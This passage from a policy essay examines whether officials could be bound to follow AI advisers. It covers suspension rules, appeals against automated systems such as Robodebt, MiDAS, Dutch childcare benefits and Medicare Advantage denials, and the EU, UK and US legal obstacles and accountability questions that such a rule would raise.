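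### Remedies and the power to suspend

To correct a mistake in one file, the panel can replace the recommendation or send it back with corrected facts. When the panel or an auditor finds a systematic error, the remedy should also reach people who did not appeal. In the shelter example, the panel could order the agency to identify all 200 defendants and reopen the cases of the 144 who are still in jail. This requires records of the information the adviser had about each person and the version that made each recommendation.

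The panel also needs a way to prevent new mistakes while engineers look for the cause. Landau and colleagues recommend that every system have an "off-ramp", a way for the agency to stop using it, even though stopping is a very hard decision after spending heavily on development. Under a deference rule, a narrower off-ramp would suspend the duty to follow the adviser only for the affected group. Judges could still read its recommendations for defendants in shelters, but could override them until the agency corrected the fault.

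Some evidence should trigger suspension automatically, because the agency that bought the adviser may be slow to admit a problem. Suppose the law tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent in each category of cases, and auditors check 200 files from each category every month. At that rate, they would expect to find ten errors a month in each category. If the law suspends the duty whenever they find 17 or more, a category whose error rate has doubled to 10 per cent has about a four in five chance of suspension in any month, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for a category still at 5 per cent. Ten categories at 5 per cent would together have roughly three needless suspensions a year.

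Needlessly suspending the duty to follow the AI's recommendations is harmful if officials' overrides make decisions worse, as they apparently did for most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. The law could reduce this harm by requiring a second sample before a suspension lasts longer than a few weeks. Where the AI's errors could cause serious harm, such as needless detention, the law might instead allow suspension on weaker evidence and accept more needless suspensions.

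Suspending the duty also returns work to officials, and an agency that has used the adviser to decide three times as many cases with the same staff cannot give them all back at once. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a related point about volume. If AI brought a regulator three times as many applications, and better screening made each review half as likely to go wrong, the regulator would still approve 50 per cent more harmful applications than before. An agency would need reserve staff, or a lawful way to postpone less urgent cases, before it could safely suspend the duty for a large category. The officials who take over must also still be able to decide such cases themselves, which they may not have done for years.

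## What happened when people appealed against automated public decisions

Nobody has yet run an appeal panel under a deference rule, but people have appealed against automated decisions for years, and official inquiries have examined several of the systems that went wrong. Their record helps show what happens to appeals when one system makes the same mistake thousands of times, but it is poor evidence of how often a good AI would err today, because most of these systems applied a crude formula or a badly designed rule.

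### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid many benefits fortnightly and reduced them according to what the person had earned that fortnight. From 2015, its Robodebt scheme checked these payments against tax records, which gave only a yearly income. The scheme spread that income evenly over the year, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes. If the average was higher than a person's reported earnings, the department invited them to prove it wrong and demanded repayment if they could not.

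Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. The department had reason to expect such errors. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that such debts might not be lawful.

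Anyone with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department and could set the debt aside. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was too weak as evidence of a debt. Many of his colleagues also had doubts. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging without considering the law that might forbid it.

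On this point, the tribunal sided with the person about four times in five. But few of those affected reached the tribunal. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put their number at more than 500,000, or roughly 900 for each of these rulings.

A ruling settled one person's debt but did not change the scheme. The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the argument would have become public, but it did not. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the key ruling. She also accepted that by not appealing, the department had in effect conceded that the ruling was correct, yet it kept averaging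 incomes for another 32 months.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, did not stop the scheme either. In April 2017 he reported that it was lawful, relying heavily on an assurance from the Department of Social Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, intentionally misled him during that investigation. In March 2019 the new head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report.

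Two women finally made the department address whether averaging was lawful by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt five days after she filed, and in both cases it tried to avoid a judgment on averaging. But it needed legal advice to defend itself, and in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. The government later cancelled the averaged debts and repaid what it had collected.

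### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims, often with no official deciding the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, claimants alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts, which many people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. If they did not reply within ten days, it allegedly recorded fraud by default. Claimants could appeal to an administrative judge, but someone who first heard of the finding when the state seized a tax refund might already have missed the deadline.

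Michigan's automated system flagged 53,633 unemployment cases for fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state unemployment agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then called for a review of all the cases.

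The agency next checked more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million. This evidence is unusually useful because agencies rarely recheck decisions that nobody has challenged. Shavell's theory of appeals relies on people who have suffered a mistake coming forward, but in Michigan tens of thousands of them did not.

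A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been paid the right amount. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed only 5 per cent of reversals at that stage to the absence of any overpayment. Some of the other claimants may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake rather than fraud.

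### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs. For several years it used a self-learning model to select claims for checks. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials still decided what parents owed, and they applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of its costs might have to repay the full €10,000.

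Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

These parents had a stronger formal right of appeal than most people in Michigan. They could object to the tax authority, then go to court, and finally appeal to the Council of State. But the Council upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. Its chairman for administrative law later apologised that it "took a strict line for too long", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021). A parliamentary committee had already concluded that judges shared responsibility with ministers, officials and parliament, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled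 wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported.

An appeal panel could repeat this failure if the law let it check only whether the adviser had applied its rule correctly. The tax authority had often done so, but the rule itself was the problem. Anyone who judged the authority by its court record would have concluded from the parents' defeats that its decisions were sound.

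### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grades, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust them, based largely on the school's past results. When pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, about 39 per cent were lower than their teachers had estimated, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

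Pupils could not appeal directly. Their school or college could, if it thought the past data were not a "reliable basis" for predicting that year's results (Whittaker, 2020, *Exams 2020*). The other grounds in Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* mostly concerned wrong data or procedural mistakes. A school could not win merely by showing that its teachers knew more about the pupil than the algorithm took into account. The education secretary promised to let pupils use mock exam results as well, but PoliticsHome reported that Ofqual suspended its guidance on this within hours of publishing it.

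The government abandoned the policy on 17 August, four days after the results. UKAuthority's *Algorithms bypassed for exam marking in England, Wales and NI* reports that pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Protest brought about this change before the appeals process could have much effect. Ofqual's chair later told MPs that the prospect of appeals had not been enough to save the policy, and doubted that any version of it would have succeeded.

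Protest worked so quickly partly because students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, so each recipient could easily believe the mistake was their own. England's remedy, which was to use teachers' estimates instead, was also blunt. The estimates were generous, and the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. The government had replaced one set of errors with another that it evidently found easier to defend.

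### Care denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member. Members often need the insurer's approval before they receive care, and the insurer saves money when it refuses.

Some insurers have used algorithms in this process. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes nH Predict, an algorithm that naviHealth used to decide where a hospital patient should recover. NaviHealth is a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the review.

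The figures do not separate denials caused by software from those caused by staff. One automated tool increased denials in a test, but according to the company's minutes, this was because of evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. If that was right, at least some of the extra denials were correct.

Patients and their doctors can appeal, first to the insurer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) calculated from official data that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of these denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered.

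The pattern was more extreme for nursing facilities that help people recover from an illness or operation. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers had denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. For appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, the figure was 97 per cent.

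An appeal can succeed too late to prevent hardship. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described a woman whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing care while she still could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment, but by then she had spent her life savings.

The Inspector General recommended that the agency that runs Medicare collect data on each request and fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews. The agency did not clearly agree or disagree. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses insurers' own figures for 2025, again found that few people appealed and that insurers reversed 67 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. These figures cover a different set of requests, so the lower rate may not reflect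 an improvement.

### What a reversal rate can show

The reversal rate depends both on which decisions people appeal and on how well the reviewer tells right ones from wrong ones, and the rate alone cannot separate the two. A perfect reviewer would reverse 80 per cent of appealed decisions if 80 per cent were wrong, but a careless reviewer who reversed four in five at random would produce the same rate.

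The appeal may also include new evidence. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In those cases, the first decision was reasonable given what was in the file, and the new document explains the reversal. An agency could prevent many such appeals by asking for the missing document before it decides.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate this high suggests that reviewers are hardly sorting good appeals from bad ones. In practice, such denials hold almost only against people who do not appeal, whether or not the insurer intends this.

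A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43 per cent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 14 to 86 per cent. The insurer at 14 per cent may have made the soundest first decisions or been the least willing to admit a mistake.

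Most importantly, the reversal rate covers only people who appealed. In 2024, 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those, or about 9 per cent of all denials. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the official data are consistent with anywhere from 9 per cent of denials being wrong (if every unappealed denial was right) to 98 per cent (if every unappealed denial was wrong).

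Only a review of a random sample of unappealed denials would establish the true error rate. It may be towards the lower end of the range, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. In Michigan, however, about 70 per cent of unappealed fraud findings did not survive review. That rate cannot simply be applied to health insurance, because Michigan's system, MiDAS, was exceptionally bad.

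An organisation can also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealth working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to find its own mistakes, but it could also approve the requests of people likely to appeal and keep denying everyone else. Its reversal rate would then fall while most of the wrong denials remained. A contract that cut the AI supplier's payment for each reversal would tempt the supplier to do the same.

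### What helped people get errors corrected

Michigan's process was weakest in how it notified people. A message sent to an account someone no longer uses may satisfy a rule requiring notice, but the person won't see it. An agency could check what share of people open their notices, and delay any penalty for those who haven't until it has reached them another way.

People in Australia also needed clearer reasons. The woman in the Robodebt example could have answered the claim at once if the letter had said the department assumed she earned the same amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and publish the underlying rules so that outside experts can check them. However, the people who write the reasons may have other aims. The Senate staff found that a medical director at Humana, another large insurer, valued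 changes to the company's standard letters because they would help "to uphold a denial on appeal".

Free legal help had the clearest effect. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, represented both women whose court cases preceded the end of Robodebt. Neither had much reason to pay for a Federal Court case over a debt of a few thousand dollars, although the result was worth far more to everyone else whose debt was based on averaged income. This is a strong argument for subsidising the first appeals that challenge a system as a whole, even if an agency charges for routine ones.

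The Royal Commission also recommended that the government stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. The government can collect a debt later, but pausing a denial of medical care would mean that the insurer pays for treatment during the appeal and may never get the money back. Still, if insurers reverse 95 per cent of appealed denials, as they did for nursing facilities, they would usually end up owing that money anyway.

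None of this is enough if each successful appeal corrects only one case, as in Australia. The Royal Commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important points of law, bringing them to senior officials' attention, and considering a body to audit automated systems. These measures would have made Carney's ruling much harder to overlook, but a department could still have read it and continued as before. A panel with power over all similar cases could prevent this, especially if its order took effect unless the agency appealed within, say, 30 days. The agency would then have to defend its system in public or correct it for everyone.

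## Whether present law lets an official be bound by an AI

Much of present law assumes that whoever signs a decision was free to refuse. In many countries, an agency that ordered its staff to follow an AI's recommendations would therefore act unlawfully unless a statute authorised the order. A statute would solve only part of the problem, because an ordinary statute cannot override a constitution or, in EU member states, EU law.

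### The EU ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises the decision and protects their rights.

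An official's signature on every decision may not exempt a deference rule from the ban, because the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

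The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Unlike the banks, which could have ignored the score, an official under a deference rule could not ignore the recommendation. A court would therefore have even more reason to treat the recommendation as the decision, whoever signed the order. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so an agency's system could be unlawful without anyone having complained.

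How the judgment applies to weaker rules is less clear. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision at one bank and only evidence at another, depending on how each bank uses it. Under a follow-or-explain rule, the answer would depend on how often officials rejected the AI's recommendations. The AI would hardly be determining the result if they rejected half, as Kentucky's judges did, but it probably would be if they rejected 2 per cent. The agency might discover this only by counting rejections.

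A statute that enacted a deference rule could use the exception for decisions authorised by law. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that such a law must require sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. An appeal panel is an obvious way to provide these rights, but the GDPR would limit its design. People can generally exercise their rights under Article 22 free of charge, which would probably rule out the appeal fees that Shavell analysed. A panel that could correct only clear errors might also be insufficient, because its members would have to uphold some recommendations they thought were wrong. The court did not decide how much power the intervening human must have.

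An AI that advises on disability benefits would face a further test because it needs health data. The GDPR allows automated decisions based on such sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest. Bail decisions fall outside the GDPR, but a 2016 directive on policing and criminal justice contains a similar ban on automated decisions, with an exception for those authorised by a law that guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

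The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes apparently would not remove this obstacle. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had agreed on a position on the whole package but the European Parliament had not.

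### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that agencies use to decide on benefits and some that assist judges. *Article 14* of the Act requires suppliers to build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

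Article 14 regulates how the supplier builds the system, and a working override button does not give an official the legal right to use it. But Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An official whom the law forbids to override the system lacks that authority.

A government could reply that the panel members are the overseers, since they can reverse a recommendation. That argument would be more convincing if the panel could take up any case without waiting for an appeal. Article 14 also requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives courts some room to accept the arrangement.

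No court has had to rule on this, because the duties do not apply yet. An amendment summarised in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert records that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Under the Act, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A deference rule would instead require officials to act on the match unless a human panel overruled it. National law can waive the two-person confirmation for the police and border authorities.

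### Judges and the European Convention on Human Rights

The most direct rejection of binding AI advice comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* in December 2025. Under the guidelines, AI outputs never bind judges, and judges need not use AI at all or justify departing from its recommendations. This goes further than the position of China's supreme court, which also treats AI results as reference material only.

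CEPEJ's reason is that indirect pressure can also undermine a judge's independence. It advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible. In cases that involve depriving someone of liberty, it would limit generative AI to technical support, so the AI adviser in the bail hearing would have no role in the decision.

The guidelines are not binding law, and they cover only generative AI in courts, so they don't apply to points-based risk scores or to benefits officers. The European Convention on Human Rights does bind all 46 countries, and two older cases suggest how its court might treat a deference rule.

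Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police must bring an arrested person promptly before a judge or a similar officer. In *Schiesser v Switzerland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that the judge or officer must be able to order release if nothing justifies detention. A judge who must follow an AI's recommendation to detain does not have that power. The panel could hold the power instead, but only if its members were independent enough to count as judicial officers and heard every detention case within a few days, whether or not the defendant appealed. A rule that bound judges only when the AI recommended release would avoid the problem.

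The other case, *Terra Woningen v Netherlands* (1996), began as a rent dispute. The Dutch judge treated a provincial authority's finding about polluted soil as conclusive. The European Court held that the landlord had not had a hearing before a proper tribunal, because the judge had given up the power to examine a decisive fact. A judge who had to accept an AI's estimate of risk would be in much the same position.

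The Convention generally lets an administrator who is not independent decide a person's rights, provided that a court with full power over the facts and the law can review the decision. A benefits agency could therefore bind its officers to an AI adviser more easily than a legislature could bind the courts.

### Official discretion in Britain

Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under changes in force since February 2026, strict limits apply only to automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, Article 22C of the UK GDPR allows full automation if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

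While the bill was before Parliament, Summers (2025) objected in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that decisions made without sensitive data can do just as much harm. But he did not want to restore the old rule, because a person involved in a decision may lack the time or technical knowledge to control it. He would base the amount of human involvement on how much empathy, judgement or discretion the decision requires.

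Data protection law is therefore less of an obstacle in Britain than in the EU, but older rules of public law are still an obstacle. If Parliament gives an official discretion, she must exercise it herself. She may follow a policy, but under *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970) she must be willing to listen to someone with a reason for an exception.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission in such cases if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague make his decision. An agency that adopted a policy of following its AI adviser unless a panel objected would make the same mistake.

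Officials must also inform themselves properly. In the *Tameside* case, reported in 1977, an education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had no adequate basis for thinking the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

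An official might fail in this duty to inform herself by ignoring a cheap and accurate forecast. She might also fail in it by accepting a recommendation when she knew that the file left out something important, such as the sister's offer of a room. *Tameside* therefore supports consulting an AI adviser more than it supports obeying one.

All these rules govern how officials use discretion, and Parliament can take that discretion away by writing into law that an official "must" follow the recommendation. Parliament has already gone further in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

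### Delegation and due process in the United States

Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. An algorithm needs a more exact standard, because someone must turn a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" into a number before the algorithm can apply it. If the statute itself set the threshold for detention, it would delegate less than most statutes do. Courts would probably still uphold the statute if Congress left the threshold to an agency, because in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) the Supreme Court allowed Congress to have a commission write binding sentencing guidelines.

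Leaving such choices to the company that supplies the AI would be riskier. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private body to help run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, partly because the body only advised the agency, which made the final decisions. Under a deference rule, the supplier's system would do more than advise. The agency would have a better defence if it controlled the model, approved each version and could itself change the weighting.

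The panel raises a separate constitutional problem in federal agencies. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not issue rulings that no superior in the executive branch could review, because they had not been appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A panel with the final say would need members appointed and confirmed in that way, or the agency head would need the power to review its decisions. Review by the agency head is easier to arrange, but it places a political appointee above the experts.

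The Constitution also bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how much the risk of error would fall with more procedure, and the burden that procedure would place on the government. The law professor Cary Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review that these requirements are pragmatic and leave considerable flexibility over how much officials must explain. An AI adviser with a low, well-documented error rate could fare well under this test.

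*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires agencies to hear welfare recipients before stopping their payments, and to base the decision on the law and the evidence at the hearing. An officer who had to sign the AI's recommendation regardless of what the claimant said would not be giving such a hearing. The panel would have to hear the claimant itself, and the payments would have to continue until it had. For disability benefits, *Mathews* allows the hearing to come after the payments stop.

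Present law leaves even less room for a binding AI in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score only if it did not determine the sentence. If a binding AI found facts that raised the maximum sentence, it would also violate the right to a jury trial, as the federal sentencing guidelines did before *Booker*.

Federal courts would give little deference to an AI adviser's interpretation of a statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading, so an agency could not defend the adviser's interpretation merely by showing that the adviser is usually right.

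Some states also require by statute that people make certain decisions. Virginia does so for bail, and a 2024 California law allows only licensed clinicians to decide that a health insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

### Colorado's presumption about AI scores

A new Colorado law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies when automated technology materially influences important decisions. The areas it covers include employment, lending and government benefits, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Under the law's rules, a decision does not count as independent merely because a person made the final call.

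In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) describes the effect on hiring of the rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026. If an employer looks at an AI's score or recommendation before or while deciding on a candidate, the rules presume that the score or recommendation influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the decision-maker also analysed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. A manager who interviewed every candidate and reviewed their work could probably rebut the presumption, but one who simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not.

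The test in an August draft quoted by Byte Back (2026) was whether the decision maker had "the authority to reach or change the decision" after an independent review. An official under a deference rule would also fail this test, because she would not have that authority.

Colorado lets employers rely on AI but requires them to tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what part the tool played, and to complete a human review within 45 days if the candidate asks for one. AI may not assist in that review. If the same duties apply to a state agency that decides on benefits, the agency might be able to adopt a deference rule, but its panel could not use a second AI to check the first. Staney notes that a court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

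Employers can also cite past decisions that went against the AI's recommendations as evidence of independence. This gives them a reason to keep some overrides on record, even if they lead to worse hiring. In a court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges' overrides increased misconduct, keeping overrides for this purpose would expose the public to more misconduct.

### A human decision or a better one

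The legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded in a 2020 article that people should not have a right to a human decision, and Coglianese agrees with him in The Regulatory Review. Their view conflicts with Article 22 and with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which would let people opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate".

Huq considers the grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects each one. People are only sometimes more accurate than machines. Human officials, too, often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. As for dignity, a benefits claimant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried stranger judge her faults than to have a machine assess her claim. Huq also suspects that the next generation will find automated decisions ordinary.

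Coglianese adds that some people already prefer automation. eBay has an automated system for resolving disputes, and customers who have needed it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about government, because a defendant cannot choose another court the way an unhappy customer can shop elsewhere.

Huq's argument removes one objection to a deference rule, but it also casts doubt on the appeal panel. He writes that when an algorithm is flawed, people are owed a better machine decision, not necessarily a human review afterwards. The invented example in which a panel added more errors than it corrected supports him. But an agency has to learn of a flaw before it can fix it, and appeals can reveal flaws, as they did with Robodebt. A panel that corrects few errors may still be worth having if someone is required to act on what it finds.

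Both scholars accept that AI may be unsuited to fundamental choices of value. CEPEJ's exception is firmer. It would leave humans to judge whether a law is constitutional, even if AI became fully capable of doing so, because the answer affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves.

### What a legislature could change

A legislature could repeal some of these obstacles outright. It would have to design the rule around others, as the following table shows.

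| Obstacle | What could overcome it |
|---|---|
| British officials' duty to use their own discretion | An Act of Parliament |
| Virginia's requirement of a human bail decision | A new state statute |
| The GDPR's ban on automated decisions | A national law with the required safeguards |
| The AI Act's requirement that overseers can override | An EU amendment, or perhaps a panel that can take up any case |
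| The Convention's requirement that a judge can order release | Prompt review of every detention by a judicial panel, or a rule that binds judges only to release |
| The US limit on unreviewable federal officials | Review by the agency head, or members whom the Senate confirms |
| The US right to a meaningful hearing | A hearing before a panel that can change the result |

The last three are constitutional, or close to it. Britain is a partial exception, because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament that violates the Convention. They can only declare it incompatible, and the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. The defendant could still take his case to the European Court of Human Rights, and Britain would be obliged by treaty to comply with the judgment.

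These limits affect a benefits agency much less than a bail court. A legislature could require benefits officers to follow an AI's recommendations if claimants had a free appeal to a panel that could decide the case afresh, payments continued where the constitution required it, and a court could review the result. A European bail judge would probably have to remain free to release a defendant whom the AI recommended detaining, so the statute could bind the judge only to recommendations for release.

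## Who answers for a decision the official had to carry out

Suppose the AI adviser recommends detention for the man arrested for burglary because it wrongly treats living in a shelter as having no address. The judge signs the order, as the law requires. The panel accepts the adviser's risk estimate and upholds the order on appeal. The man spends three weeks in jail and loses his job, and two months later an auditor discovers the fault.

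Someone should answer for those three weeks, but that could mean explaining the decision, taking the blame, compensating the man, or changing the system. *Judicial Accountability* (Bernstein, 2025) defines accountability as making reasoned decisions and justifying them to others who can evaluate, influence or override them. That definition covers explanation and some power to change the result, but not blame or compensation.

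### Explanation, blame, compensation and change

The judge can truthfully explain that a statute required her signature, but that does not explain why the man was judged dangerous enough to jail. The supplier can find out how its model handles addresses. The agency can explain why it chose this version and how it tested it, and the panel can explain why it upheld the estimate. Only the legislature can defend the 20 per cent threshold. No one should expect a man in a cell to question all five, so the statute should make one of them, most sensibly the agency, collect the answers and send him a single reply.

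Blame should depend on what each party could have known and done. The judge deserves some if she noticed the shelter and the law let her refer the case, but she said nothing. The agency deserves more if it never tested the AI adviser on homeless defendants, and so does the supplier if it knew of the fault. The panel is at fault if the man's appeal mentioned the shelter and nobody looked into it, and the legislature is at fault if it barred the panel from questioning any risk estimate.

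Recommendations already give judges some protection from blame, as Albright argues about Kentucky. A binding recommendation would give them far more. The danger is that nobody else then takes the blame. The judge can point to the statute, the agency to the supplier's test results, the supplier to the agency's data, and the panel to its standard of review. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

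The state can compensate the man before these arguments are settled, because it can pay him without deciding who was careless. Changing the system is harder. The judge can only report the fault. The panel can reverse one order, or suspend the duty for everyone in a shelter if the law allows it. The supplier can repair the model, and the agency can insist on the repair. The legislature can change the threshold or repeal the rule. In the Robodebt affair, the tribunal recognised the error but could not end the scheme, and the department continued it despite having the power to stop.

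### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the evidence is against this. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were. It is also strange for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

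Green's second objection is that these policies protect the wrong people. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false face-recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds that the people who chose and sold such a system bear more responsibility than those who used it. He also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public grew concerned.

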